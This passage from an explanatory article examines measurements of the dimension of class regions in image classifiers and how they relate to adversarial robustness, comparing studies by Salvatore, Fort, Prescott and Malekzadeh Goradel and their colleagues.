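The search starts from noise that already varies equally in all directions, so the samples' dimension may come from that noise. For a million samples of pure uniform noise, the participation ratio is about d/(1 + d/1,000,000), which is 3,063 for d = 3,072 and about 130,800 for d = 150,528. These almost exactly match the values reported for the two networks without resistance to attacks. The search evidently moved the noise so little that its variances hardly changed.

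This still shows that nearly every noise image has a confident example of the class close by, but the participation ratio then adds little to a direct measurement of the distance. The ratio also falls automatically when the search moves the images farther. Suppose the search displaces each noise image along 100 fixed directions, independently from sample to sample. The ratio stays at about 3,070 if the average squared displacement is 1, but drops to about 200 if it is 600. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks had squared distances of around 600 and ratios of around 250.

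The comparison with photographs has a similar problem. The figures of 10 and 20 describe only photographs, but people can also confidently recognise a cat in images that nobody would photograph, such as one with visible noise over it. If photographs have a participation ratio of 10 and the same total variance as uniform noise, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every pixel value makes the images vary in all 3,072 dimensions but raises the ratio only to about 12.5.

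Two checks started from photographs instead of noise. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search for the class "truck" from photographs of other classes. The distances were slightly shorter than those from noise but closely tracked them, which supports their claim about distance. The other check, which used an older method, supports the claim of high dimension. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, started from a training image of another class and searched only within a random subspace through it. They increased the subspace's dimension until the search reached 50% probability for the target class, then subtracted that dimension from 3,072. The resulting estimate was above 3,000 for every CIFAR-10 class.

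So the high dimension isn't only an artefact of starting from noise. But the subspace method doesn't measure how near the boundary is, because it doesn't limit how far the search can go. For a two-class linear classifier, a random line through any input almost always crosses the boundary, so the method gives 3,071 dimensions whether the boundary is near or far.

### Correlation and cause

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that the participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose. Robust accuracy is the share of test images still labelled correctly under attack, and it ranged from 0% to about 70%. Networks with lower ratios also had confident regions farther from random images. Both trends also held on ImageNet. In the most robust networks, samples from a few classes with the lowest ratios were recognisable as animals. One network with 71% robust accuracy produced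 a recognisable deer, dog and horse from classes with ratios of 80, 133 and 140. Nearly all other samples looked like noise.

This study did not vary the dimension while holding everything else fixed. Adversarial training pushes the boundary away from the training images, which could both raise robust accuracy and lower the ratio by making the search travel farther. The 90% threshold may also exaggerate the trend. Ordinary networks often give correctly classified test images at least 95% probability, but robust ones give them only 60% to 70%. The search on a robust network must therefore find an image that gets a higher probability than a typical correctly classified test image.

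A network can also be considerably robust despite a high dimension. One of the networks had 43% robust accuracy even though its region for frogs had a ratio of 3,016, almost the maximum.

Fort and colleagues had found the opposite correlation. Their networks with higher-dimensional class regions were more robust to Gaussian noise and to common image corruptions, such as blur. Dimension also increased with network width and training set size. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of robustness, networks and measures of dimension, but they make it hard to treat dimension alone as the cause of fragility. A direct test would be to reduce the dimension without adversarial training and check whether robust accuracy rises.

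### Data or network

The measurements suggest that the geometry of the data is not the main cause. The classes are too localized for the bounded-density theorem to apply, and the half-space estimates of concentration by Prescott and colleagues stay low even for perturbations of 16/255 per pixel, twice the usual limit. Expanding a region that held 5.2% of CIFAR-10 images by that amount raised its share to only 7.3%.

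The decline in robustness with image size is also avoidable in principle. A classifier for 256 × 256 images could average each 4 × 4 block of pixels and pass the result to a network for 64 × 64 images. Averaging never increases the mean square error, so an attacker would need at least as large an error as against the small network. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on Food-30, the error needed against the small network is 3.16 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 8.65 × 10⁻⁵ for the network that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained directly on the larger images.

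However, averaging removes fine detail and reduces accuracy somewhat. The data may still matter because it may contain fine cues that improve accuracy but that a small perturbation can reverse. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much of the trend comes from the geometry, the data or the architecture. The enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs best isolate the network's share because enlarging them adds no new cues. Ordinary networks still became more vulnerable on these photographs as d grew.
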